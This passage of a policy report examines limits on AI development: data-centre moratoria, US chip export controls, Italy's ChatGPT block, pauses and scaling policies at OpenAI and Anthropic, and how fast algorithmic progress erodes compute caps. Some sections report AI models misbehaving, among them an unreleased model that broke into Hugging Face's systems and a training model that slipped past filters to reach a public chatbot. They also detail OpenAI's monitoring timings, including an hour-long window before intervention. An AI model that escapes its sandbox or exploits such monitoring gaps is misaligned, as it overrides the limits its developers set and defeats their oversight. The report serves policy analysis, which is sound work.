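| Singapore | None published | About three years, and almost four to the first allocation | The government kept it, then reopened selectively | Growth moved to Johor | Replaced by rationing |
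| Amsterdam | About one year | About one year, then a new halt from 2025 | The city wanted to save land and power | Growth only in set areas, then none | Deliberate renewal, then a stricter limit |
| Dublin | To 2028 | Almost four years | The grid operator kept it; the regulator replaced it | Almost no new grid connections | Deliberate renewal, with the halt replaced by conditions |

### Choosing who may build

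Singapore's rounds resemble a deliberate review. Officials compare proposals, publish standards for energy efficiency, and can change both the standards and the capacity on offer between rounds. They raised that capacity from zero to 80 megawatts and then to 200, and they learned from the first round before announcing the second. Singapore still faces the original constraint, a shortage of land and clean power.

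But each round settles only who may build and how much, not whether the government should be rationing data centres at all. The rationing also benefits the owners of existing data centres, who gain without having to compete in any round. Very little space in Singapore's data centres is empty, and rents are among the highest in the world. Suppose scarcity lets an owner charge an extra $50 a month per kilowatt. The four winners of the first round would gain $48 million a year from their 80 megawatts, and the owners of the 1,400 megawatts that already existed would gain $840 million a year.

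Those owners have a reason to prefer small rounds, much as airlines at LaGuardia preferred to keep their slots. But there is no public sign that they have kept the rounds small, and several of them want to expand. The contest has also admitted a newcomer, GDS, alongside Equinix, Microsoft and AirTrunk, which already operated in Singapore when they won.

Managed allocation in Singapore is therefore both a real review of the terms and a lasting advantage for incumbents. Amsterdam also reopened under a quota but closed again when the grid filled up, which suggests that a quota does not guarantee a lasting reopening. Dublin instead lets any company that brings enough power apply, so the number of new centres depends on what developers can supply rather than on how many applicants officials choose.

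A government that rationed computing power for AI could select developers by contest or admit everyone who met a condition. A contest could choose the developers with the best safety record, but it would need expert judges and would give the winners a reason to want later rounds kept small. A condition could be proof that inspectors can monitor what a site's chips are doing. This would protect incumbents less, as long as existing centres had to meet it too, but the government would give up control of the total amount of computing power. That matters if the limit is meant to slow AI development and not just to keep it visible.

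## Limits on chips, models and releases set by governments and AI companies

Data-centre pauses affect AI development slowly, through the supply of computing power. Governments and AI companies have also limited who can buy AI chips, what developers may train and who may use the resulting models. Hardly any of these limits had an end date. The US government reversed its main limits after the president or trade policy changed, and the companies that paused work decided for themselves when it was safe to resume.

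### Export limits on AI chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, with no end date. The rule covered chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's computing power for most AI work but had slower links, so the company could still sell it in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. US officials extended the restrictions to the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limit.

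In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the limits to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and about twenty other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country, including India, Poland and Saudi Arabia, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, or twice that if its government reached a security agreement with Washington. Companies that met American security standards could build beyond a country's cap.

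A country at its chip cap could still have trained very large models. At 40 percent of their top speed, 50,000 H100s take about six days to perform 10²⁵ operations, ten times the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Like a pause on new data centres, the rule would mainly have limited how many such models a country could train.

Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, two days before its public consultation closed, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, announcing technology deals with the country, whose chip imports the rule would have capped. Nvidia had criticized the rule from the start, whereas the AI developer Anthropic had asked the government to keep and strengthen it.

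The Diffusion Rule ended without restricting a single shipment. Its ending is closest to expiry because nothing equivalent replaced it, but it ended because a new administration reversed its predecessor's decision, not because of an end date. In Oh's bargaining model, a permanent limit is hard to remove because any veto player can protect it. Veto players protect a statute much more than an agency's rule, because the next president appoints the people who run the agency.

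A limit can change quickly even under one president, as happened with Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to talks over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, and officials argued that selling an outdated chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from these sales.

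In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for a 25 percent share. A January 2026 rule replaced the near-automatic refusal of export licences for such chips with case-by-case review. The rule required tests by an outside laboratory and limited a company's shipments to China to half of what it sold in the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. In nine months the government went from blocking the H20, which performs at most 148 trillion operations a second, to licensing the H200, which performs about 989 trillion, nearly seven times as many.

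Looser American rules did not immediately lead to sales. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to help domestic chipmakers, and in late February 2026 Nvidia said it had earned nothing from the few H200 shipments that Washington had approved. Smuggling also makes it hard to say with confidence how much the controls held back. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024.

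The controls on China appear to be eroding. They formally remain in place, but redesigned chips, smuggling and new licences have each weakened them at different times. Competition between states does not readily explain this, because it should favour keeping an export control, which holds back a rival without burdening the country's own AI developers. But the chipmaker's losses were immediate and easy to count, while the security benefit was uncertain, so a president looking for a trade deal could treat the limit as something to bargain with. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, was still urging the government in November to keep "holding the line on export controls".

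### A reporting duty and a national block

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report AI models above a compute threshold but did not cap compute. They had to tell the government about any model they were training or planning to train with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report any cluster with a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. Such a cluster would need almost a month at 40 percent of its top speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. The European Union later chose a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for a separate set of duties.

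Biden's order had no end date. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, nearly 15 months after Biden signed it. The first models that outside analysts placed above 10²⁶ operations of training compute, such as xAI's Grok 3, came out the following month. The reporting duty may have applied while developers were training them, but it ended before it could cover later models of that size.

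Nobody reviewed what the reports had shown before Trump revoked the reporting duty. He had promised as a candidate to cancel the order. Presidents have kept the Iran emergency going for 47 years because renewing it takes only one signature a year. A president could end the reporting duty just as easily, so a limit that depends on one official lasts only as long as that official supports it.

Italy's block on ChatGPT is the only government limit here that ended because the company met its conditions. At the end of March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that the company had no clear legal basis for training on that data, did not tell people it was using their data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. In April the authority listed the changes that would let the service return,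 most of them due by the end of the month.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks. OpenAI had added an age check, an explanation of how it used personal data and a form for people to opt out of having their data used for training. The regulator continued its wider investigation until December 2024. This was deliberate renewal, and the limit's design made it easier because the regulator could check each demand within days, OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back, and Italy did not have to persuade any other country to act.

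Some users also got round Italy's block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while searches for tools that disguise a user's location rose. A longer block would probably have restricted mainly people who did not know how to get round it. Removing a service from one country also did nothing to slow the training of new models.

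### OpenAI's two pauses

AI companies have begun to limit themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the first pause. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that another, Astra, might have reached what OpenAI calls a Critical level of hacking skill. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

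OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release for two weeks. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks.) The company had already stopped some research uses of its models straight after the Hugging Face incident, and it restarted these one at a time. Many tasks involving Astra stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned also stayed on hold. Some work was therefore paused for longer than the two weeks reported in headlines, while OpenAI continued smaller training runs to test its safeguards.

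Before resuming, OpenAI separated risky tasks from the internet and from one another, removed standing access rights and began using its own models to attack its defences. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its stronger models. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more thorough systems, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the work. A model could therefore misbehave for an hour before anybody intervened. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

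The second pause followed about a month later. On 20 September a model that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run and then all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further attacks on its own system. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with no live internet access for frontier training.

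During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants, though OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". By November OpenAI had adopted safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central system could also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though somebody still had to decide to give the order.

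Both pauses fit the pattern of the 2014 pause on virus research, which officials lifted once they had a procedure for reviewing each project. The main difference is who decides. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, everyone involved in the decision works for OpenAI or sits on its board. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

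OpenAI can also change the rules. The 2025 version of the framework requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework when it announced that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI had good reasons to rewrite it, because much of the document dated from 2023, when the dangers were hypothetical. But a limit gives weaker assurance if the company it applies to can revise it just when it starts to restrict what the company does.

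The August review missed the gap that a model used in September. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the research groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. No review finds every flaw, and OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders look, but the findings suggest that it met its condition for resuming while being less secure than it may have thought.

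### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if their abilities outpaced its safety measures. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was on course to cause a catastrophe.

A new version in October 2024 widened the exception. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that this would add little to the risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to regulate.

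The promise did affect Anthropic's decisions at this stage. In May 2025 the company applied stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make dangerous weapons. It had to have those protections ready or delay the release, as a conditional limit should require. The policy did not lead to a public halt in training.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Its new policy commits it to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company explained that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that testing had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not achieve the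 strongest protections without help. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety.

The commitment eroded over 29 months. The policy stayed in place under the same name, but each revision narrowed the circumstances in which it would force Anthropic to stop. The change could also be called deliberate renewal, since Anthropic reconsidered the promise and gave four reasons. However, none of those reasons was evidence that the danger had fallen, and two concerned what rivals and governments had failed to do.

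OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a system with high-risk capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

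The last condition slows a race to lower standards but does not prevent one. Suppose three companies have safeguards of strength 10, 8 and 5, and the first two have adopted OpenAI's clause. If the company at 5 releases a dangerous system, the other two may lower their safeguards to 6, provided they judge that this would hardly change the overall risk. If the least careful company later drops to 3, they may follow it to 4. The clause lets the least careful company's safeguards determine how far the others may lower theirs, and each of them has less influence over that company than a regulator would.

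Anthropic did not stop in August 2026 when OpenAI did. It had just published a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Three months later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

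Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. By the end of 2026, Anthropic's position was therefore less absolute than its 2023 promise, though the company was acting with more restraint than it ever had while that promise was in force.

### Releases for approved users only

A company can also train a model and then limit who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and gave access only to about a dozen large partners and some 40 other organisations so they could fix their systems first. It set no date for a general release, but said it wanted to offer models of this strength widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous uses.

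By November it had partly done that. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

The public therefore got the capability when Anthropic judged that the safeguards were ready, while the version without them stayed restricted. This resembles deliberate renewal, although the reviewer is again the developer. It also has a drawback, as the example of airport slots would suggest. Approved organisations can find and fix flaws with a tool that their smaller competitors may not have, so they may prefer the approval process to stay demanding. There is no sign so far that they have lobbied for this.

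The newsletter The Default State describes a government request to stagger the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as the first practical test of a US executive order on frontier models. The order's framework is voluntary and rules out requiring a licence before release, so a company could refuse such a request.

Limiting customers' access to a model still leaves its developer free to use it in designing the next one. Anthropic took a small step toward restricting this in November 2026, when it said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. Lotz describes the period as experimental. The AI Futures Project has suggested waiting nine months, about twenty times as long.

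### A working review or a short break in a race

| Measure | Planned first term | Actual length | Who wanted to keep or end it | Practical effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | No end date | Four months | Nvidia opposed it; Anthropic supported it; the Trump administration dropped it | No shipment restricted | Reversed, closest to expiry |
| H20 licence requirement | No end date | About four months until the first licences | Nvidia opposed it; critics of China in Congress supported it | Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion | Reversed through licences |
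| US reporting duty | No end date | Nearly 15 months | Biden adopted it; Trump revoked it | Reports, with no limit on training | Reversed, closest to expiry |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | Until OpenAI complied | About four weeks | The regulator kept it; OpenAI wanted to return | No normal access in Italy | Deliberate renewal, ended after changes |
| OpenAI's August pause | None published | Two weeks, longer for some work | OpenAI decided both | Training stopped on its newest models | Ended after its own review |
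| OpenAI's September pause | Until it had fixed and tested its systems | 11 days | OpenAI decided both | Training, testing and tool use stopped | Ended after its own review |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | No end date | 29 months | Anthropic adopted and narrowed it | Stronger safeguards, no known halt | Erosion |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | Still running | Anthropic may extend it | Next model postponed to January | Undecided |
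| Mythos restrictions | Until safeguards were ready | Eight months so far | Anthropic keeps them for Mythos | Approved organisations only | Partly relaxed after its own review |

The company pauses can be interpreted in two ways. They may have been reviews that worked, in which a company noticed a danger, stopped, made changes and resumed when it had evidence that the changes were good enough. Or the companies may have stopped for only as long as they could without falling behind competitors, and had to fit the safety work into that time.

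OpenAI's conduct supports the first interpretation. It named a condition for ending the September pause before resuming work. It also kept some work on hold after the two weeks in August ended, and accepted permanent losses. OpenAI also says the September pause hurt its competitive position, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

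But none of the pauses was long enough to distinguish between the two interpretations. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, OpenAI's 11-day pause used up 12 percent of such a lead, and Anthropic's six-week pause will use up 46 percent. A company could pause for either length of time and remain competitive. A pause that outlasted the company's lead and continued until the safety work was done would be much stronger evidence for the first interpretation.

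Outsiders also had little way to check on the pauses. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not confirm this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public did not know that its pause was over. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would have set it back little. Another comment on the post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capability work to safety, which is harder to explain as scheduling. It is also uncertain how much the pause set OpenAI back, because chips that are not training models can serve customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company was so short of computing power in September that it stopped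 accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that had affected other organisations, and another incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. A company has its own reasons to stop and fix a problem like that, whatever its rivals do, but it has less reason to stop for a danger that would fall on everybody and has not yet appeared. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint in this respect, because no incident forced it.

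The companies say that rivalry limits what they can do alone. Altman told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause in coordination with competitors, though agreement might be difficult. On 30 November, hours after Anthropic disclosed its delay, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman wrote that the limits "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases". This condition for relaxing the limits is vague because it does not specify whose confidence would count.

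The proposal also did not explain who would enforce the limits. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses much of what models gain by reasoning at length before they answer. Amodei's proposal relies more on legislation. He asks for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators working inside each company, and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

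Both companies are asking for a shared limit after showing that they can manage a short one alone. The request could be both sincere and convenient, because a common rule would remove the risk of falling behind while it was in force. Anthropic's delay may provide better evidence before any such rule exists. Pretraining is due to begin in January 2027. If the security work is late by then and a competitor has released a stronger model, the company will have to choose between starting on schedule and keeping its condition that the security work be finished first.

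## How fast a fixed compute cap loses its force

OpenAI's 11-day pause was too short for training methods to change much. Even if methods became ten times more efficient every year, they would improve by only about 7 percent in 11 days. Over several years, however, better methods can erode a cap on training compute even if every developer obeys it.

### The arithmetic of erosion

Let C be the cap, in training operations, and let k be the factor by which better training methods reduce the operations needed for a given capability each year. If k is 3, a developer needs a third as many operations a year later. After t years, a model trained at the cap is as capable as one that would have needed C × kᵗ operations when the cap began. To hold capability constant, the government would have to lower the cap to C / kᵗ.

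Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and training methods become k = 3 times more efficient each year. After three years they are 3³ = 27 times more efficient, so a model trained at the cap matches one that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. To prevent this, the government would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

Small differences in k compound into large ones. Over three years, the cap weakens by a factor of 8 if k is 2 and 1,000 if k is 10.

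### Estimates of k

Nobody can observe k directly. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, led the best-known study in 2024. His team fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. The 95 percent interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64. The study covered only pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, and Dario Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

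Ho and other researchers later combined many benchmarks into a single scale of capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), they assume that

capability = a × ln(compute) + b,

where b reflects the quality of a developer's methods and data. They estimate that a is 0.168 and that b rises by 0.297 a year among leading models. A developer can therefore reach the same capability each year with ln(compute) lower by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means about six times less compute. The value of a depends on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, and the range for k runs from 2 to 50.

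Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft international agreement, used a simpler method. For each level of capability, he plotted the least compute any developer had used to reach it and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median fall of 16-fold per year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Taking other studies into account, Scher guesses 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable because the results for different levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. But the same critic expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year, and so agreed that 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress.

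In February 2026 Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The estimate includes post-training, the further training of a model after pretraining. Ho added that his guess might change from day to day.

The lowest estimates of algorithmic progress come from experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the compute savings to larger ones. They could account for improvement of about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. Neither figure includes post-training, and the second leaves out much of what developers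 gain from better data.

| Estimate | Method | k | Published range | A 10²⁵ cap after three years matches | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 | None given | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 | None given | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho's 2024 study | Statistical model, pretraining only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
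| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model of benchmark scores | 6 | 2 to 50 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| Ho's 2026 review | Judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 10²⁸ | 10²² |
| Scher | Judgement, after measuring the least compute used | 20 | 2 to 200 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher estimates how fast developers catch up with a capability others have already reached. They can copy methods and train on the leading model's answers, so catching up is probably easier than reaching a new level first. His estimate is therefore more relevant to a national cap with stronger models abroad, or to a cap that leaves stronger models in use. If a worldwide cap stopped everyone at the frontier, a lower value of k would be more realistic, because nobody would be ahead to copy.

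### Why a 13-fold fall in price is not k

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) measured the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one case it fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

The figure of 13 is based on the price customers pay to run a finished model, whereas k concerns the operations needed to train one. It is therefore a poor substitute for k, even though it is close to Ho's best guess of 10. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper, when engineers serve more customers per chip, or when competition cuts profits. A developer can also train a small model for longer than usual so that it reaches a given score at a lower running cost, which reduces the price of that score but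 increases the training compute behind it.

The timing of the price drops suggests that falling profit margins explain part of them. Prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye think companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, they found that the price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition leaves little room for a markup on them. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the price still fell about threefold a year. This is an estimate of how quickly running a model becomes more efficient, so it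 is only a rough check on k.

### Other routes around a cap

A cap on training compute doesn't count the operations that reasoning models use to work through a problem before they answer. According to an estimate in Ho's review, the first reasoning models gained about as much on some maths and science tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

Scher cites the Chinese developer Alibaba, whose Qwen3-30B-A3B model came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. A cap would encourage developers to use less compute for training and more for running models, and the hardware for running them is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year,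 while the chips' raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. If that ratio held for today's models, a developer under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP could distil a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Distillation alone cannot make the smaller model much more capable than the one it learns from, so it matters most if stronger models stay in use or developers outside the cap keep building them.

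Developers can also keep training a model they already have. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A 2023 study found that individual post-training techniques usually improved models by the amount that 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numerical settings that define it, anyone with suitable chips can continue the training, and no government can recall the copies. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

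A developer might also split one large run into several that each stay below the cap. It could train a model in stages and call each stage a new model, or train eight specialised parts with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and combine them into a system that used 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Training the parts separately is usually less efficient than a single run, but it may still be better than stopping at the cap.

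The definition of training compute can close some of these routes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law journal, notes that there is no agreed standard and that most estimates count only the final pretraining run. The EU AI Act counts all compute meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. That definition would cover a model trained in stages, but not the extra operations a reasoning model performs for each customer.

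### Would methods improve more slowly under a cap?

All the estimates of k come from years in which developers were also training ever larger models. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If methods improved partly because of that growth, a cap would also reduce k.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give the strongest evidence for this. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and about 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so the benefit of switching grew with the size of the training run. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data together accounted for 88 percent of the efficiency improvement the researchers could explain.

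They estimate that at a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods might have improved only 20-fold from 2012 to 2023, or by a factor of about 1.3 a year. They also warn that researchers may overlook ideas that work only at large scale. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulation, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

However, their largest runs used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, at least a million times less than the caps under discussion. Developers under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP could already use every method that works at that scale. They would miss only the improvements that start to help above the cap, and nobody knows how many of those remain.

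In 2025, Peter Barnett, another contributor to the draft agreement, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop each one. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to dramatically slow the development of new methods. However, he gave every innovation equal weight, so the half that needed more compute could include the most valuable ones.

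Better data may also keep k high. Ho points out that models improved a lot in the year before his review even though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale do. AI systems could also speed up the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that improving methods is largely intellectual work, which developers may be able to automate relatively early.

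A cap on the size of each run also leaves the total compute for research unlimited. A company that could not do one run of 10²⁷ FLOP could do a hundred runs of 10²⁵ instead, and test far more ideas at that scale than it does now. For these reasons, a cap would probably lower k but leave it well above 1. k would fall further if the government also limited research, as the draft agreement proposes, or limited the total compute each company could use for it.

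### The jump when a limit ends

An overhang builds up when hardware and methods improve during a limit but developers cannot fully use them. Suppose a government halts all training for t years. If the compute available for the largest run grows by a factor g each year and methods improve by a factor k, the jump when the halt ends is

jump = gᵗ × kᵗ.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If g, the yearly growth in hardware, is 2.5 and k, the yearly gain from better methods, is 3, a two-year halt would allow a jump in effective compute of 6.25 × 9, or about 56-fold. Effective compute is the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. With k at 10, the jump would be 625-fold.

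Better methods weaken a cap while it lasts, but they also make the jump at its end smaller than after a complete halt, because developers are already using them. If a two-year cap is set at the size of the largest run so far, models on its last day already include the ninefold gain from methods, and only the 6.25-fold growth in hardware remains. The jump is larger if the cap is set well below the largest existing run. If that run is 100 times the cap, lifting the cap would allow a 100-fold jump on the first day and a 625-fold jump after two years, even if nobody has saved up any new methods.

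Critics of a pause argue that such a jump would be more dangerous than steady progress, because developers would pass through several levels of capability with little time to test each one. Supporters reply that few people propose removing every limit in a single day. The formula supports part of each argument. Without a limit, better hardware and methods would have spread the same growth over two years, so a halt delays the growth but fits it into a shorter period once the halt ends. A large training run also takes months, which leaves some time to react.

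The size of the jump depends heavily on whether companies would keep buying chips they could not use for larger training runs. They could still earn money from most of those chips by serving customers, and Epoch AI reports that demand for chips exceeds supply. Anthropic's spending on computing has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's has been tripling, although these figures include spending on training.

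Buying chips only to store them until a cap ends would be a poor investment. A dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before, so a company that waited three years would get 2.2 times as much for its money. Investors also pay for data centres partly because they expect better models, and a long cap would weaken that expectation.

Hardware would therefore probably keep growing under a training cap, but more slowly than it does now. If chip purchases stopped completely, g would be 1 and a two-year halt would leave only the ninefold jump from methods. A known end date would reduce this slowdown, because companies would order chips and start building data centres before it arrived. A limit on data centres would slow hardware growth directly, but methods would keep improving. No AI limit has lasted long enough to test these predictions.

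### How laws keep a threshold current

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law doesn't forbid training runs above this threshold. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than most models trained with that much compute, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to an unusually capable model below the threshold.

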